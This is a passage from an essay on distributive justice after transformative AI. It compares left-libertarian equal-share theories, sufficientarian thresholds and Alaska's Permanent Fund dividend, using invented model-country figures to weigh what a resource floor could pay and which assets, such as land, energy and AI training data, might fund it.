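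Vallentyne and his co-authors defend the equal claim to nature separately from self-ownership, which does not imply it. They think agents who direct their own lives have a special status, which explains why it is wrong to strike them or take their organs. Nobody made the land, so nobody can use that status to claim more of it than others. A talented person might deserve more of what people produce together, but talent seems a poor reason to get more of an unowned island.

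"Equal" could still mean several things. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, prefers rules under which people may take natural resources without asking but must pay if they take too much. He rejects the view that everybody may use resources and nobody may own them, because you cannot make secure plans if others may take the apples you have gathered. He also rejects the view that anyone who wants to own a resource needs the community's consent, because asking everyone's permission is usually slow, expensive or impossible.

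Vallentyne holds that this condition applies as long as someone owns the resource. If two people divide an island fairly and two more arrive ten years later, the old division is no longer fair, even though the first two did nothing wrong. He applies the same reasoning to discoveries of oil.

Vallentyne also argues that a minimum is not enough. In his example, nature could give everyone a marvellous life, but one person takes so much that the others have merely adequate lives and hers is better still. This satisfies a sufficiency condition, yet he sees no reason why she should keep the whole surplus just because she came first. In the model country, a floor of $30,000 would take only a quarter of the resource rent, and Vallentyne's objection would apply to landowners keeping the rest.

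His argument supports a payment larger than a bare minimum, but a less secure one. It entitles people to a share of whatever natural resources are worth. If someone invents a cheap substitute for a valuable mineral, the rent from that mineral falls and so does each person's share, even if the payment no longer covers what people need to live on.

### Steiner's global fund

Hillel Steiner, one of the founders of contemporary left-libertarianism, holds that each person may take an equal share of raw natural resources, and that anyone who takes more must compensate the others for the excess at its competitive value, the price that supply and demand would set. According to Fried, Steiner would pay the proceeds into a global fund and divide them equally among everyone.

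Steiner's fund is global because a country's territory is a natural resource. If a farmer must justify keeping a fertile valley, so must the nation that contains it. George's tax could give citizens of a mineral-rich country a large dividend and people in a barren country almost none, a difference that Steiner's fund would remove.

Suppose the other 900 million people in an invented world live in countries where resource rent is $10,000 per head. Total rent is then $12 trillion from the model country and $9 trillion from the rest, and an equal share is $21,000 per person. The model country must send away $99,000 of its $120,000 per head. Its inhabitants still receive seven times the $3,000 they would have had from a national land tax before the transition, but the $21,000 buys less housing than $3,000 did then.

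In later work, Steiner also counts inherited genetic information as a natural resource, because no human created it. His theory of natural resources can then justify compensating people with unlucky genes. Fried objects that this approach seems to turn everyone's talents into common property, leaving self-ownership with very little to protect.

### Otsuka's unequal shares

Two people given the same sum may have very different lives if one needs expensive care. Michael Otsuka rejects equal amounts for this reason. *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann and Ogden 2018) quotes his proviso, which lets people acquire unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire "an equally advantageous share". Under it, a person whose physical or mental constitution would leave them worse off, through no fault of their own, has a claim to more.

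Suppose that one in ten people in the model country has a disability, and that each of them needs an extra $100,000 a year to have the same opportunity for a good life as everyone else. Assume for simplicity that people's opportunities are otherwise equal. The supplement for these ten million people costs $1 trillion. The remaining $11 trillion of resource rent provides $110,000 for each person, so a disabled person receives $210,000 in total.

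The shares depend on the size of the pool. If resource rent came to $3 trillion, disabled people would get $120,000 each and others $20,000. If it were only $300 billion and the supplement cost the same, disabled people would get $30,000 each, far less than they need, and everyone else would get nothing. Otsuka's rule therefore does not guarantee a minimum to people who are already well placed.

Vallentyne thinks this is the most plausible form of libertarianism, because equal shares can still leave some people with wonderful prospects and others with miserable ones. In his version, people who use more than their share pay the full competitive value of the excess to those with poorer opportunities. Nobody has to do everything possible to promote equality, and someone who takes no more than their share owes nothing. But Vallentyne's and Otsuka's views require comparing opportunities across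 a whole population. Kogelmann and Ogden doubt that officials could make such subtle judgements, and suggest that in practice officials might fall back on equal amounts of resources.

### Van Parijs and scarce jobs

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Philippe Van Parijs asks how large an unconditional income a society can pay everyone. According to Fried, he counts as shareable all the external means that help people pursue a good life, whether nature or human beings produced them. These include gifts and inheritances as well as land. This raises the question of whether the shared pool also includes wealth created by AI.

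Jobs are the most unusual of the resources to be shared. Van Parijs observes that wages often stay too high for everyone who wants work at the going rate to find it, unlike in a textbook labour market. Some people therefore have good jobs while others with the same skills have none. Suppose a nurse earns $50,000, and the wage would be $40,000 if every qualified nurse could compete for her job. The extra $10,000 is a rent she receives because jobs are scarce, much as a landowner receives rent because land is scarce. Van Parijs thinks unemployed nurses have a claim to part of it.

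Measuring this rent for every job would be hard, so Van Parijs uses an income tax as an approximation. He would set the tax at the rate that raises the most revenue in the long run and pay out the proceeds as a basic income, with additional help for people with severe disabilities. In the model country, suppose that people earn $2.5 trillion in wages before tax when the rate is 60%, but only $1.5 trillion when it is 80%, because the higher rate discourages work. The 60% tax raises $1.5 trillion and the 80% tax raises $1.2 trillion. Van Parijs would choose the 60% rate, which pays everyone $15,000 a year.

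However, this source of money shrinks as human work loses its value. Total wages after the transition are $3 trillion, so even a 100% tax that discouraged no one from working would raise only $30,000 per person. A scheme based on his theory would have to rely on the other resources he considers shared.

The table sets the proposals side by side, using the invented figures above.

| Version | Who pays | Who receives | Annual payment after the transition |
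|---|---|---|---|
| Paine | Heirs, from estates | Everyone at 21, then yearly from 50; disabled people earlier | Depends on the value of estates |
| George, with equal dividends | Landowners | Every citizen, equally | $120,000 |
| Steiner | Holders of more than an equal share | Everyone in the world, equally | $21,000 |
| Otsuka | Holders of more than a fair share | People with poorer opportunities receive more | $210,000 if disabled, otherwise $110,000 |
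| Van Parijs, wages only | People with earnings | Everyone in the society, with extra help for severe disability | $15,000 |

### How much of the value comes from nature?

The payments differ partly because these philosophers disagree about how much of what people own comes from nature. Fried's critique centres on this disagreement. She quotes Steiner's own remark that everything depends on what counts as "natural", and argues that left-libertarians have no principled way to decide. Some count only land and minerals, while others add language, science, public works and functioning markets. Van Parijs also suggests including a work ethic that people absorb from their culture.

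The same difficulty arises for a single plot of land. An exceptional farmer might make $100,000 a year from a field after paying for her equipment. An ordinary farmer would make $60,000 from it and could earn $40,000 elsewhere, so ordinary farmers would pay up to $20,000 a year to use the field. If this competitive rent is nature's share, the exceptional farmer owes $20,000 and keeps $80,000.

But the farmer could have made nothing without any land. Fried describes a bargaining argument from Vallentyne and Allan Gibbard that if society owned all natural resources, it could charge each user up to the full benefit they get from them. Society could then charge the farmer up to $100,000. Fried calls this a strained reading of "equal shares", because the farmer would pay more than her neighbour for the same land just for being better at using it. Fried's objection seems justified, since a farmer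 who has to pay for the whole value of her talent gains little from owning herself.

Left-libertarians who want to protect earnings face another difficulty, because almost nobody could earn much without customers, teachers, co-workers and roads. Fried accepts that these contributions are real, but says the argument based on them has "no logical stopping point". Paine used the same argument to justify taxing personal property.

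Her other main objection is to how left-libertarians spend the money. She asks why it is right to give more to people because they lack talent if it is wrong to take more from people because they have it. Otsuka answers that giving them more is fair. But ordinary egalitarians give the same reason, and someone who accepts it could justify the transfer without a theory of who owns the earth.

Vallentyne and colleagues reply that some left-libertarians are openly egalitarian. Their theory remains distinctive because it addresses how anyone could acquire natural resources before addressing how to divide what people produce together. It also applies across borders, whereas the liberal philosopher John Rawls applied his strongest principles of equality within a single society. Vallentyne and colleagues point out that egalitarians also disagree about what equality means, and nobody concludes that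 egalitarianism is incoherent.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a family of views, but it does not tell an official how to divide the farmer's $100,000. The three philosophers offer only their definition of natural resources, and admit that left-libertarians disagree about whether to share only the value of unimproved resources or also the value of opportunities to improve them. In *Left-libertarianism, once more*, Fried (2005) repeats that self-ownership is too indefinite to settle such questions and that the theory is familiar egalitarianism in disguise.

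Competitive rent is probably the best way to value the natural part of land, because an assessor can estimate what people would bid for a bare plot. But those bids reflect more than nature, since people pay far more for an empty plot in a city than for one in a desert. The size of the equal share depends heavily on the estimate of resource rent. If that rent were only 1% of output, in line with Locke's higher estimate of how much value labour adds, the equal share in the model country would be $6,000 rather than $120,000.

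### A case for weaker limits

Kogelmann and Ogden ask how the rules for claiming land affect what people produce from it, whereas the argument so far has been about how to divide natural resources that already have a certain value. They use a mathematical model to compare a strict proviso, which limits each household to an equal share of unowned land, with a weak one, which lets a household claim as much as it can.

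There are two households, A and B, and initially nobody owns the land. Each household wants leisure and two kinds of goods: a simple one, such as apples, and an advanced one, such as wheat from a modern farm. A household can claim land only by investing in it. The output *y* of the advanced good depends on the amount of land *L*, the amount of labour *l* and the number of periods *k* in which someone has improved the land:

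$$y = \gamma^k \min(L, l), \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Production requires both land and labour, and each round of investment multiplies output by γ. At first, household A can invest at no cost, while investing is too expensive for household B. This could be because A has more ability or lives near better land. In the next period, A keeps its advantage with probability *p*, and otherwise the advantage passes to B. The households trade goods, labour and land in competitive markets.

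Under the weak proviso A claims all the land immediately. Under the strict one A claims half, and the other half lies idle. The weak proviso therefore produces more investment and more output, and A certainly gains. What happens to B over two periods depends on whether B's luck changes:

- If B remains at a disadvantage, it could not have claimed the idle land anyway. It is at least as well off under the weak proviso, and may be able to buy better land from A.
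- If B gains the advantage, it can claim the idle land free of charge under the strict proviso. Under the weak one it has to buy land, but A has already improved it.

B does better under the weak proviso if improvements are productive enough (a high γ) or if disadvantages last long enough (a high *p*). Over a long enough period, both households are better off under the weak proviso, whatever the values of γ and *p*, because the early investment keeps producing returns. Kogelmann and Ogden also let A take more than half the land if it pays B for the excess. The conclusion stays the same, because the charge discourages A from claiming and improving all the land at the start.

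This result seriously challenges left-libertarians who want equal shares because they care about people with bad luck. In the model, the strict proviso does not eliminate inequality, and it eventually makes the unlucky household poorer than it needed to be. Kogelmann and Ogden say that their result does not refute other reasons for equal shares, such as giving everyone a stake in the world or preventing some people from dominating others.

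Two assumptions limit what the model implies for a resource floor after transformative AI. First, it assumes that production needs labour, which lets B support itself and buy land. If A could run the farm with machines alone, B might have nothing to sell, and better land would not help it. Second, the model assumes that land starts out unowned, so a charge can discourage people from claiming it. In the model country, by contrast, people already own the land, and they owe a tax on its unimproved value whether or not they invest. The result is therefore more relevant to resources that nobody has yet claimed or developed.

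Each "household" lasts for generations, so the members who benefit from early investment may not be the ones who went without land. An official who chose the weak proviso for the sake of later generations would still have to decide what people should live on in the meantime.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from natural resources since 1982. According to Fortune (2025), the state created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 with money from oil. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, so oil can support a lasting income even though it will eventually run out. Everyone who qualifies, including children, receives the same amount.

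The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the fund was worth $83 billion in 2025 and that the year's $1,000 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million. This implies about 685,000 recipients, with roughly $121,000 in the fund for each. That amount is close to the $120,000 equal share in the model country, but people there would receive their share every year, while the Alaskan figure is each recipient's portion of the fund's total value.

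Most of the money that Alaska draws from its Permanent Fund goes to public services rather than dividends, and it pays for 50% to 60% of state operations. The Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains that the legislature has set the size of the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, and describes a split of 75% for public services and 25% for dividends. The state then divides the dividend money equally among eligible applicants.

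| Year | Dividend | Energy relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,403.83 | $298.17 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

The 2024 figures come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2024 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount and Energy Relief* (2024), and the 2026 figures from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). KSTK (2026), a local radio station, reported that the 2026 energy payment came from extra state revenue after the war with Iran pushed up oil prices. The Juneau Empire notes that dividends since 2020 have been larger in election years. The table fits that pattern, though high oil revenue helps explain both of the larger payments.

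Of the philosophers' proposals, George's is closest to Alaska's scheme, which makes equal payments within one territory. Steiner would object that people outside Alaska get nothing, and Otsuka would object that disabled residents get no more than anyone else. The payment is also far too small to live on.

Alaska protects the principal of its Permanent Fund but gives the dividend it pays residents no similar protection. Under the old formula, each resident would have received about $3,800 in 2025, according to Fortune, and the governor had proposed about $3,900, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Legislators approved $1,000, the smallest in the programme's history after adjusting for inflation, when the fund stood at $83 billion.

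## Sufficiency: enough for everyone

An equal share of natural resources may be too small to live on, as Alaska's dividend is. Sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, starts from what a person needs. It sets a sufficiency threshold, a level below which people's claims have special weight. Wendt's proviso makes such a threshold a condition of private property, but most sufficientarians defend a threshold without a theory of how property began.

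In *Why sufficiency is not enough*, Casal (2007) distinguishes two claims within this view. The positive claim is that it is especially important for people to live above the threshold, free from deprivation. The negative claim is that once everyone does, principles such as equality have no bearing on who should get what. Defending a resource floor requires only the positive claim, which few philosophers dispute. But if the negative claim is also true, people in the model country who have enough have no valid complaint about who gets the rest of the $60 trillion.

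### Frankfurt's case against equality

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt started the modern debate with a 1987 article, "Equality as a Moral Ideal". *How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields, 2025) discusses one of his examples. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the units are shared equally, each person gets four and all ten die, but if eight people get five each, eight live and two die.

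This is a strong case against insisting on equal shares whatever the result. But it does not support the negative claim, because nobody in it has more than enough. Suppose another delivery raises the supply to sixty units. The ten people can now have five each, with ten left over. The negative claim implies that giving all ten extra units to one person is no worse than giving everyone one more. Many people who would abandon equality to save eight lives will not accept that.

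Frankfurt holds that a person has enough money when he is content with what he has, or when it is reasonable for him to be content. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, points out that these are different tests. An investigator could find out whether someone is content, but whether it is reasonable for them to be content depends on what people owe one another. The second test is more useful for setting a floor, since a person who has never known comfort may be content with very little, and a billionaire may never be content.

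In 1987, Frankfurt called differences in wealth among people who all have enough "of no moral consequence". In his later book *On Inequality*, he called them "of no special or deliberate concern". The later wording is easier to reconcile with worrying about inequality because of its effects.

### Crisp's compassionate spectator

*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) arrives at a threshold by rejecting two rival views. Crisp scores people's well-being on a scale that runs to about 100. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself must say that a world where everyone is at 9 is in one way better than a world where half the people are at 99 and half at 100. Crisp finds this hard to believe. He hypothesizes that the concern for relative fairness grew out of envy.

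The priority view avoids this problem by giving more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, without comparing people's positions. Crisp objects that enough small benefits to people who are well off can then outweigh large benefits to people who are badly off. Suppose that raising someone from level 1 to level 2 counts for 100, from 2 to 3 for 99, and so on down to 3 for a move from 98 to 99. Relieving the pain of ten people, which lifts each from 1 to 51, is worth 10 × 3,775 = 37,750. Giving an excellent chocolate to each of 15,000 people at level 98, which lifts them to 99, is worth 15,000 × 3 = 45,000, so the priority view ranks the chocolates above the pain relief.

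A defender of priority could give less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are well off. Crisp replies with his Beverly Hills case. Ten "Rich" people are at level 80 and 10,000 "Super-rich" people are at 90. A gift of fine wine could go to either group and would raise each member by 2. Crisp thinks it absurd to favour the ten because they are worse off. Even if the groups were the same size, he would see no reason to favour either. He concludes that priority for the worse off must stop at some level below theirs.

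Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, stresses that the scores represent well-being, not money. A millionaire with a painful illness might score far below 80, so the case does not show that priority ends at any particular income.

Crisp locates the threshold by imagining an impartial spectator who enters into everyone's situation and feels compassion for those who are badly off. This compassion ends when a person has enough. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people receive it, and the worse off those people are. Any non-trivial benefit below the threshold takes absolute priority over any benefit above it. Crisp's intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone.

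He also thinks that the spectator should consider both a person's whole life and their present condition. A woman who has lived very well but is now dying in pain has a stronger claim to pain relief than a poorer person has to a small lasting improvement. A floor based on compassion should therefore cover people who were once rich.

Larry Temkin objects that compassion takes no account of responsibility. Two people may be equally badly off, one by bad luck and the other through her own fault, and he thinks only the unlucky one is entitled to compensation. Timmer reports Anders Herlitz's reply that policies that secure a social minimum should disregard responsibility. Temkin's objection would also rarely apply to poverty caused by full automation, since hardly anyone could be blamed for not having a job.

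Absolute priority is harder to defend. If the threshold is 25, Crisp would rather raise one person from 22 to 24 than raise any number of people from 26 to 100. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that this rule would leave nothing for anyone to consume above the threshold, because rare diseases or accidents will always keep some people below it.

Suppose 100,000 people in the model country have such a disease, and every extra treatment relieves it a little. If $30,000 a year is enough for a healthy person, a floor at that level would leave $57 trillion a year. Absolute priority would send all of that to the patients, at $570 million each. Everyone else would live on $30,000 a year in a country that produces $600,000 per person.

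Crisp's exception for trivial benefits would stop some of this spending, but not spending on treatments that bring real relief. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (Benbaji 2006) describes a weaker version in which priority shrinks continuously to zero as people approach the threshold, and the size of a benefit counts at every level. This is a better basis for a floor because a very large benefit to people who have enough can outweigh a very small one to people who do not.

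### Casal's hospital

Casal rejects the negative claim itself. In an example that Timmer quotes, a hospital already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort when it receives a donation that includes rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films. The administrators arbitrarily give all these luxuries to a few patients. Casal calls this unfair, although every patient still has enough. She also argues that the negative claim gives no reason to prefer progressive to regressive taxes, even when the taxpayers are the super-rich and people who barely have enough. Farrelly (2007) writes in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal concludes sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

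Axelsen and Nielsen's *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* defends the negative claim by setting a demanding threshold. It holds that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life. It is easier to be indifferent to inequality among people that secure. But a higher threshold also means that the negative claim applies to fewer people.

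Another defence is that people who object to inequality are worried about deprivation. *Health sufficientarianism and health inequality* (2026) argues that social inequality in health concerns us because of the risk that some people's health is deficient in absolute terms. That is plausible for health, but it does not explain Casal's example, because no patient there risks missing anything essential.

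Axelsen and Shields suggest that a threshold works better as a boundary of justice than as a rule for weighing claims. Nobody, however lonely, can demand that the state supply a fiancé, because such a claim is not a matter of justice. Perhaps the same is true of a claim to more than enough. This would explain why claims above the threshold count for nothing, whereas Crisp's principle only ranks them below other claims. But Axelsen and Shields say the proposal depends on a suitable explanation of why justice stops at the threshold. They consider, for example, whether the value of goods or the demands of justice can be completely satisfied.

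Casal's example still seems persuasive despite these replies. The luxuries are a windfall that no patient earned, so no patient has a better claim to them than any other. Land and minerals are a windfall in the same sense. The example is therefore more persuasive about the $12 trillion of resource rent in the model country than about wealth that particular people produced.

### Shields's shift

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, keeps the positive claim and replaces the negative one. He argues that we have weighty reasons to make sure that people have enough. Once they do, he says, our reasons for benefiting them further still decline in weight, but the rate of decline changes abruptly.

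An invented formula illustrates this. Let *x* be a person's income in thousands of dollars, and let *w* be the moral weight of giving them one more dollar:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 100 - 2x & \text{if } x \le 30 \\ 40 - 0.05\,(x - 30) & \text{if } 30 < x \le 600 \end{cases}$$

An extra dollar has a weight of 80 for someone with $10,000, 40 for someone with $30,000, and 11.5 for someone with $600,000. The weight falls continuously as income rises, but forty times more slowly above the $30,000 threshold than below it. Above the threshold, it still matters who gets the money, but small differences in income matter much less.

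The reasons can also change in kind, as in Timmer's example of schooling. Below a threshold, we might care about education because being educated is good for a person. Above it, we might care about equality, because parents who spend far more on their own children give them an advantage over others in competing for the same opportunities.

Shields's version can accommodate Casal's hospital case, since fairness may still govern luxuries after everyone's needs are met. But it commits its supporters to very little. Timmer notes that it is even compatible with the negative claim, which is one way reasons could change. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold and Frankfurt as indifferent to it. It suggests that an agnostic may have practical reasons to address insufficiency and leave other inequalities aside.

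A common practical argument for sufficiency is that it is easier to achieve than equality. Nielsen (2025) defends sufficientarianism in *The Pragmatic Argument* but rejects this argument for it. He seems right to be wary, because whether sufficiency is easier depends on where the threshold is set. Before the transition, the model country could have divided its resource rent equally, at $3,000 each, far more easily than it could have given everyone $30,000, which would have taken half of its output.

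### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Casal finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none when they reach a threshold. Richard Arneson similarly argues that a small change in someone's circumstances should not greatly change what others ought to do for them. He adds that qualities such as meaningful agency come in degrees, so no particular level marks where justice begins or ends.

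Timmer replies that many other theories also involve sudden changes of priority. John Rawls, for example, puts basic liberties ahead of equal opportunity, so a person may abruptly lose priority once their liberties are secure. This shows that the problem is widespread, but a critic can reject Rawls's ranking too.

Timmer's other replies are more helpful. A threshold can mark a real difference without being exact, just as day differs from night although no exact moment separates them. Some goals can also be met completely, and a person who is free from deprivation gains nothing in that respect by becoming "extremely" free from it. Where doubt remains, a fair democratic procedure can choose a figure, provided people can challenge it later. Officials could also treat unclear cases as falling below the threshold.

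This last rule becomes much more affordable as a country grows richer. Suppose experts in the model country agree that enough is between $25,000 and $35,000. Choosing $35,000 for everyone costs $1 trillion more than choosing $25,000, which is a sixth of output before the transition and a sixtieth afterwards.

An unconditional floor also avoids one practical form of the problem. If a government pays only people with incomes below $30,000, someone just under that limit may lose a large benefit by earning one more dollar. If it pays everyone, nobody loses the payment by earning more, though the level of the floor still affects how much people receive.

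### Counting heads and the worst off

Frankfurt's medicine case may suggest that the aim is to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) proves that counting how many people reach the threshold is the only way of ranking outcomes that satisfies three axioms. Symmetry means that the ranking does not depend on which person is in which position. Separability means that people unaffected by a choice do not affect the ranking. The third axiom expresses a sufficientarian judgement about who has enough. Crisp's principle is compatible with symmetry and separability, because both allow extra weight for the worst off, so he would have to reject the third axiom.

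Minimizing the number of people below the threshold, or the headcount, can leave the poorest people with nothing. Suppose an official has $1 million to distribute and the threshold is $30,000. A thousand people have $29,000 each, and a hundred have nothing. The money could bring all of the thousand up to the threshold, but only 33 of the hundred. To minimize the headcount, the official should give everything to the thousand.

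Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, calls this version obviously unacceptable. If neither of two people can reach the threshold, a headcount makes it irrelevant that one of them dies painfully at age ten. He is right, but a sufficientarian need not accept the headcount. Timmer distinguishes priority for people below the threshold from priority for benefits that carry people over it. Crisp gives priority to people below the threshold, with the most weight on the worst off, so he would have a strong reason to help the hundred people with nothing.

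Adding up everyone's shortfall would not settle which group to help, since $1 million reduces the total by $1 million whoever receives it. The official needs a rule that gives large shortfalls more weight. If the official squares each person's shortfall before adding, giving $10,000 to each of the hundred reduces the total fifty times as much as giving $1,000 to each of the thousand.

The conflict largely disappears when a country can afford to bring everyone up to the threshold. In the model country after the transition, it would arise mainly for people whom no amount of money can bring up to the threshold, such as patients with incurable diseases.

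### Several thresholds

Some sufficientarians, including Benbaji and Robert Huseby, use more than one threshold on the same scale. Suppose people in the model country need $10,000 to survive, $20,000 to take part in ordinary social life, and $30,000 to be autonomous, meaning they can refuse an employer or patron they dislike. These sums are invented and ignore price changes. If survival comes first, the official with $1 million gives $10,000 to each of the hundred people who have nothing.

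This protects the worst off much better than a single threshold, though counting only how many people fall short could still favour those just below the survival line over those far below it. That is less troubling when falling short means death, as in Frankfurt's case, because spreading the medicine evenly would save nobody. Above the survival line, partial help often does some good, so how far a person falls short should matter too.

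Using several thresholds also makes each one easier to justify, because each is tied to something specific that a person can do. But social participation and autonomy come in degrees, so someone still has to choose a figure for each.

Martha Nussbaum instead sets a separate threshold for each of ten capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. A high level of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so an official cannot treat a large income as compensation for lost freedom. But as Timmer observes, if one person lacks health and another lacks control over their environment, Nussbaum's view does not determine whom to help first.

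Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* combines a fixed threshold like Crisp's with one that moves according to relative fairness. In a fast-growing economy, the moving threshold could entitle people to more as others became richer. This resolves Casal's complaint, but only by giving up the idea that what others have makes no difference once a person has enough.

### Enough for everyone, and almost everything for a few

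Suppose one million people own all the land and capital in the model country. They receive $57 trillion a year and pay $3 trillion of it to give every inhabitant a floor of $30,000. Everyone also earns the average wage of $30,000. The other 99 million people have $60,000 each, while each owner has about $54 million, or 900 times as much. If $60,000 is enough, the negative claim implies that this division is not unjust.

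People who think inequality is bad in itself would object even if the owners lived on a distant island and never affected anyone else. Crisp's levelling-down argument counts against this view, since destroying the owners' wealth would help nobody. Casal's hospital example supports it, at least for wealth that came as a windfall, though a sufficientarian can reasonably remain unpersuaded.

The owners' power, however, does affect other people. Suppose they want to halve the floor, which would save each of them $1.5 million a year. If every owner spent 1% of their income on the campaign and everyone else spent 1% opposing it, the owners would have $540 billion and their opponents $59 billion. The owners might still lose, since votes and courts also matter. But if Drago and Laine are right to worry about states that no longer need their citizens' work, the opponents would probably have little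 else to bargain with.

Political influence is a positional good, meaning its value to one person depends on how much others have. An amount that was enough can become too little when others gain more. A sufficientarian can therefore hold that everyone needs enough influence as well as enough money, and that having enough influence requires something close to equality. On this view, the negative claim can be true of comfort and luxury, but great wealth is still unjust if it leaves other people with almost no say.

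Great wealth can also raise the cost of having enough. If owners bid against everyone else for scarce land, rents rise, and people who could once afford a home on $60,000 may no longer be able to. According to *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Frankfurt traces the harms of inequality to an absolute lack of resources, so he could say these people are harmed because they no longer have enough. His doctrine would then require either a higher floor or some limit on what owners may buy.

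Some philosophers go further and propose an upper limit on wealth, a view Ingrid Robeyns calls limitarianism. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) considers whether sufficientarians should accept such a limit. People who worry about the power of the rich need not support one, because a country could instead ban large political donations, protect the floor in its constitution, or give everyone a stake in the capital. But someone who thinks rich owners would evade or repeal these measures has a reason to limit fortunes even if inequality is harmless in itself.

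### When output rises or collapses

The table compares the three justifications for a floor when the model country's output rises tenfold and when it falls by three quarters from its original level, to $1.5 trillion. It uses Nozick's version of the proviso and George's version of equal shares. Resource rent is 20% of output in the boom and 5% in the collapse, and the figures again ignore price changes.

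| Justification (invented figures) | Output rises to $600,000 per head | Output falls to $15,000 per head |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean proviso | Owners top up anyone below $2,000 | The same, though more people may qualify |
| Equal shares | Everyone receives $120,000 | Everyone receives $750 |
| Sufficiency, by headcount | Everyone can have $30,000, at a cost of 5% of output | 50 million people can have $30,000, and the others get nothing |
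| Sufficiency, survival first | The same | Everyone can have $10,000, which leaves $0.5 trillion for higher thresholds |

Equal shares give people the most in the boom and the least in the collapse, when they most need help. Sufficiency gives people the strongest claim in the collapse, because it can draw on all output, not just resource rent. In the boom, it gives them only a quarter of what equal shares would.

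A country could combine them by promising everyone the larger of an equal share of resource rent and the highest threshold it can afford for all. In the boom, people would receive $120,000, which would answer Vallentyne's complaint that landowners keep the surplus. In the collapse, they would still have enough to survive.

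## Deciding what is shared: land, knowledge, AI capital and space

Paying everyone the larger of an equal share and a sufficiency threshold requires a source of money. The shared pool could include land and minerals, inherited knowledge, AI companies and their hardware, and outer space.

| Candidate (model country, invented figures) | Annual income after the transition | Per head |
|---|---|---|
| Land, energy and minerals | $12 trillion | $120,000 |
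| AI firms, hardware and other produced capital | $45 trillion | $450,000 |
| Inherited knowledge and training data | No separate income, but it raises all the others | – |
| Space | Nothing until someone uses it | $0 |

The $45 trillion is the capital share of 95% minus the 20% of output that is resource rent.

### Land, energy and minerals

The supply of land stays fixed even when machines can make more machines. When machine labour is plentiful, builders have enough workers to put up a tower on any plot, so they bid against each other for the plots. The same goes for copper ore, or a river that could cool a data centre. The owners of these resources collect more rent without doing anything.

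Rent could still shrink as a share of output if machines can easily replace natural resources. Let *R* be the quantity of natural resources and *M* the quantity of everything else that goes into production, including workers, machines and software. In a standard economic model,

$$\frac{\text{resource rent}}{\text{all other income}} = c\left(\frac{M}{R}\right)^{(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

where *c* is a constant and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose *M* grows 4.75-fold in the model country while *R* stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises from 5/95 to 20/80, so rent goes from 5% to 20% of output. If σ is 2, rent falls to about 2.4% of output.

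Whether rents rise probably depends on the resource. Manufacturers can recycle copper or use aluminium instead, but land near the people one wants to live among has few substitutes. The case for rising rent is therefore strongest for well-located land.

Energy could be extremely plentiful. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, puts humanity's energy use at roughly 10¹³ watts and the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% of that sunlight for eight billion people would give

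$$\frac{0.05 \times 2 \times 10^{17}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 1.25 \text{ million watts per person}$$

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers matched its efficiency, one person's share could power 62,500 artificial workers.

Only about half the sunlight that reaches the Earth gets to the surface. To collect this much energy there, even panels that turned half of that light into electricity would have to cover a fifth of the Earth, an area equal to more than two thirds of its land. Unless the panels floated on the sea or orbited the planet, they would compete with homes and farms for land, so abundant energy could help make land expensive.

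The energy estimate also doesn't determine how much money a share would bring in. Over a year, 1.25 million watts comes to about 11 million kilowatt-hours. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be worth about $550,000, but at a tenth of a cent, only about $11,000. The price would depend on how much useful work people could get out of the energy.

The main practical advantage of this pool is that landowners cannot respond to a tax by moving their land abroad or producing less of it. The main objection is that many of them paid full price for their land. A pensioner whose only asset is a small house on a valuable plot might owe a large tax without receiving any rent in cash. A government could defer the tax until she sells or dies. Minerals, unlike land, run out, so a country that hands out all its mineral income each year is using up an asset. Alaska saves part of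 its oil money for this reason.

### Inherited knowledge and training data

AI companies train their models on books, websites, photographs and computer code that other people made, which suggests that everyone owns part of the result. This claim could rest on what people have contributed or on what they have inherited, and the choice between the two affects who gets paid.

Suppose an AI company in the model country earns $1 trillion a year from a model trained on the writing of all 100 million inhabitants. The company would earn nothing if it had none of this writing, but only $10 less if it lacked one person's. Paying each inhabitant that $10 would cost $1 billion, a thousandth of the company's income. If the inhabitants bargained as a group, they could demand almost all of the income, up to $10,000 each. The company could equally argue that the writing would have earned nothing without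 its engineers and computers.

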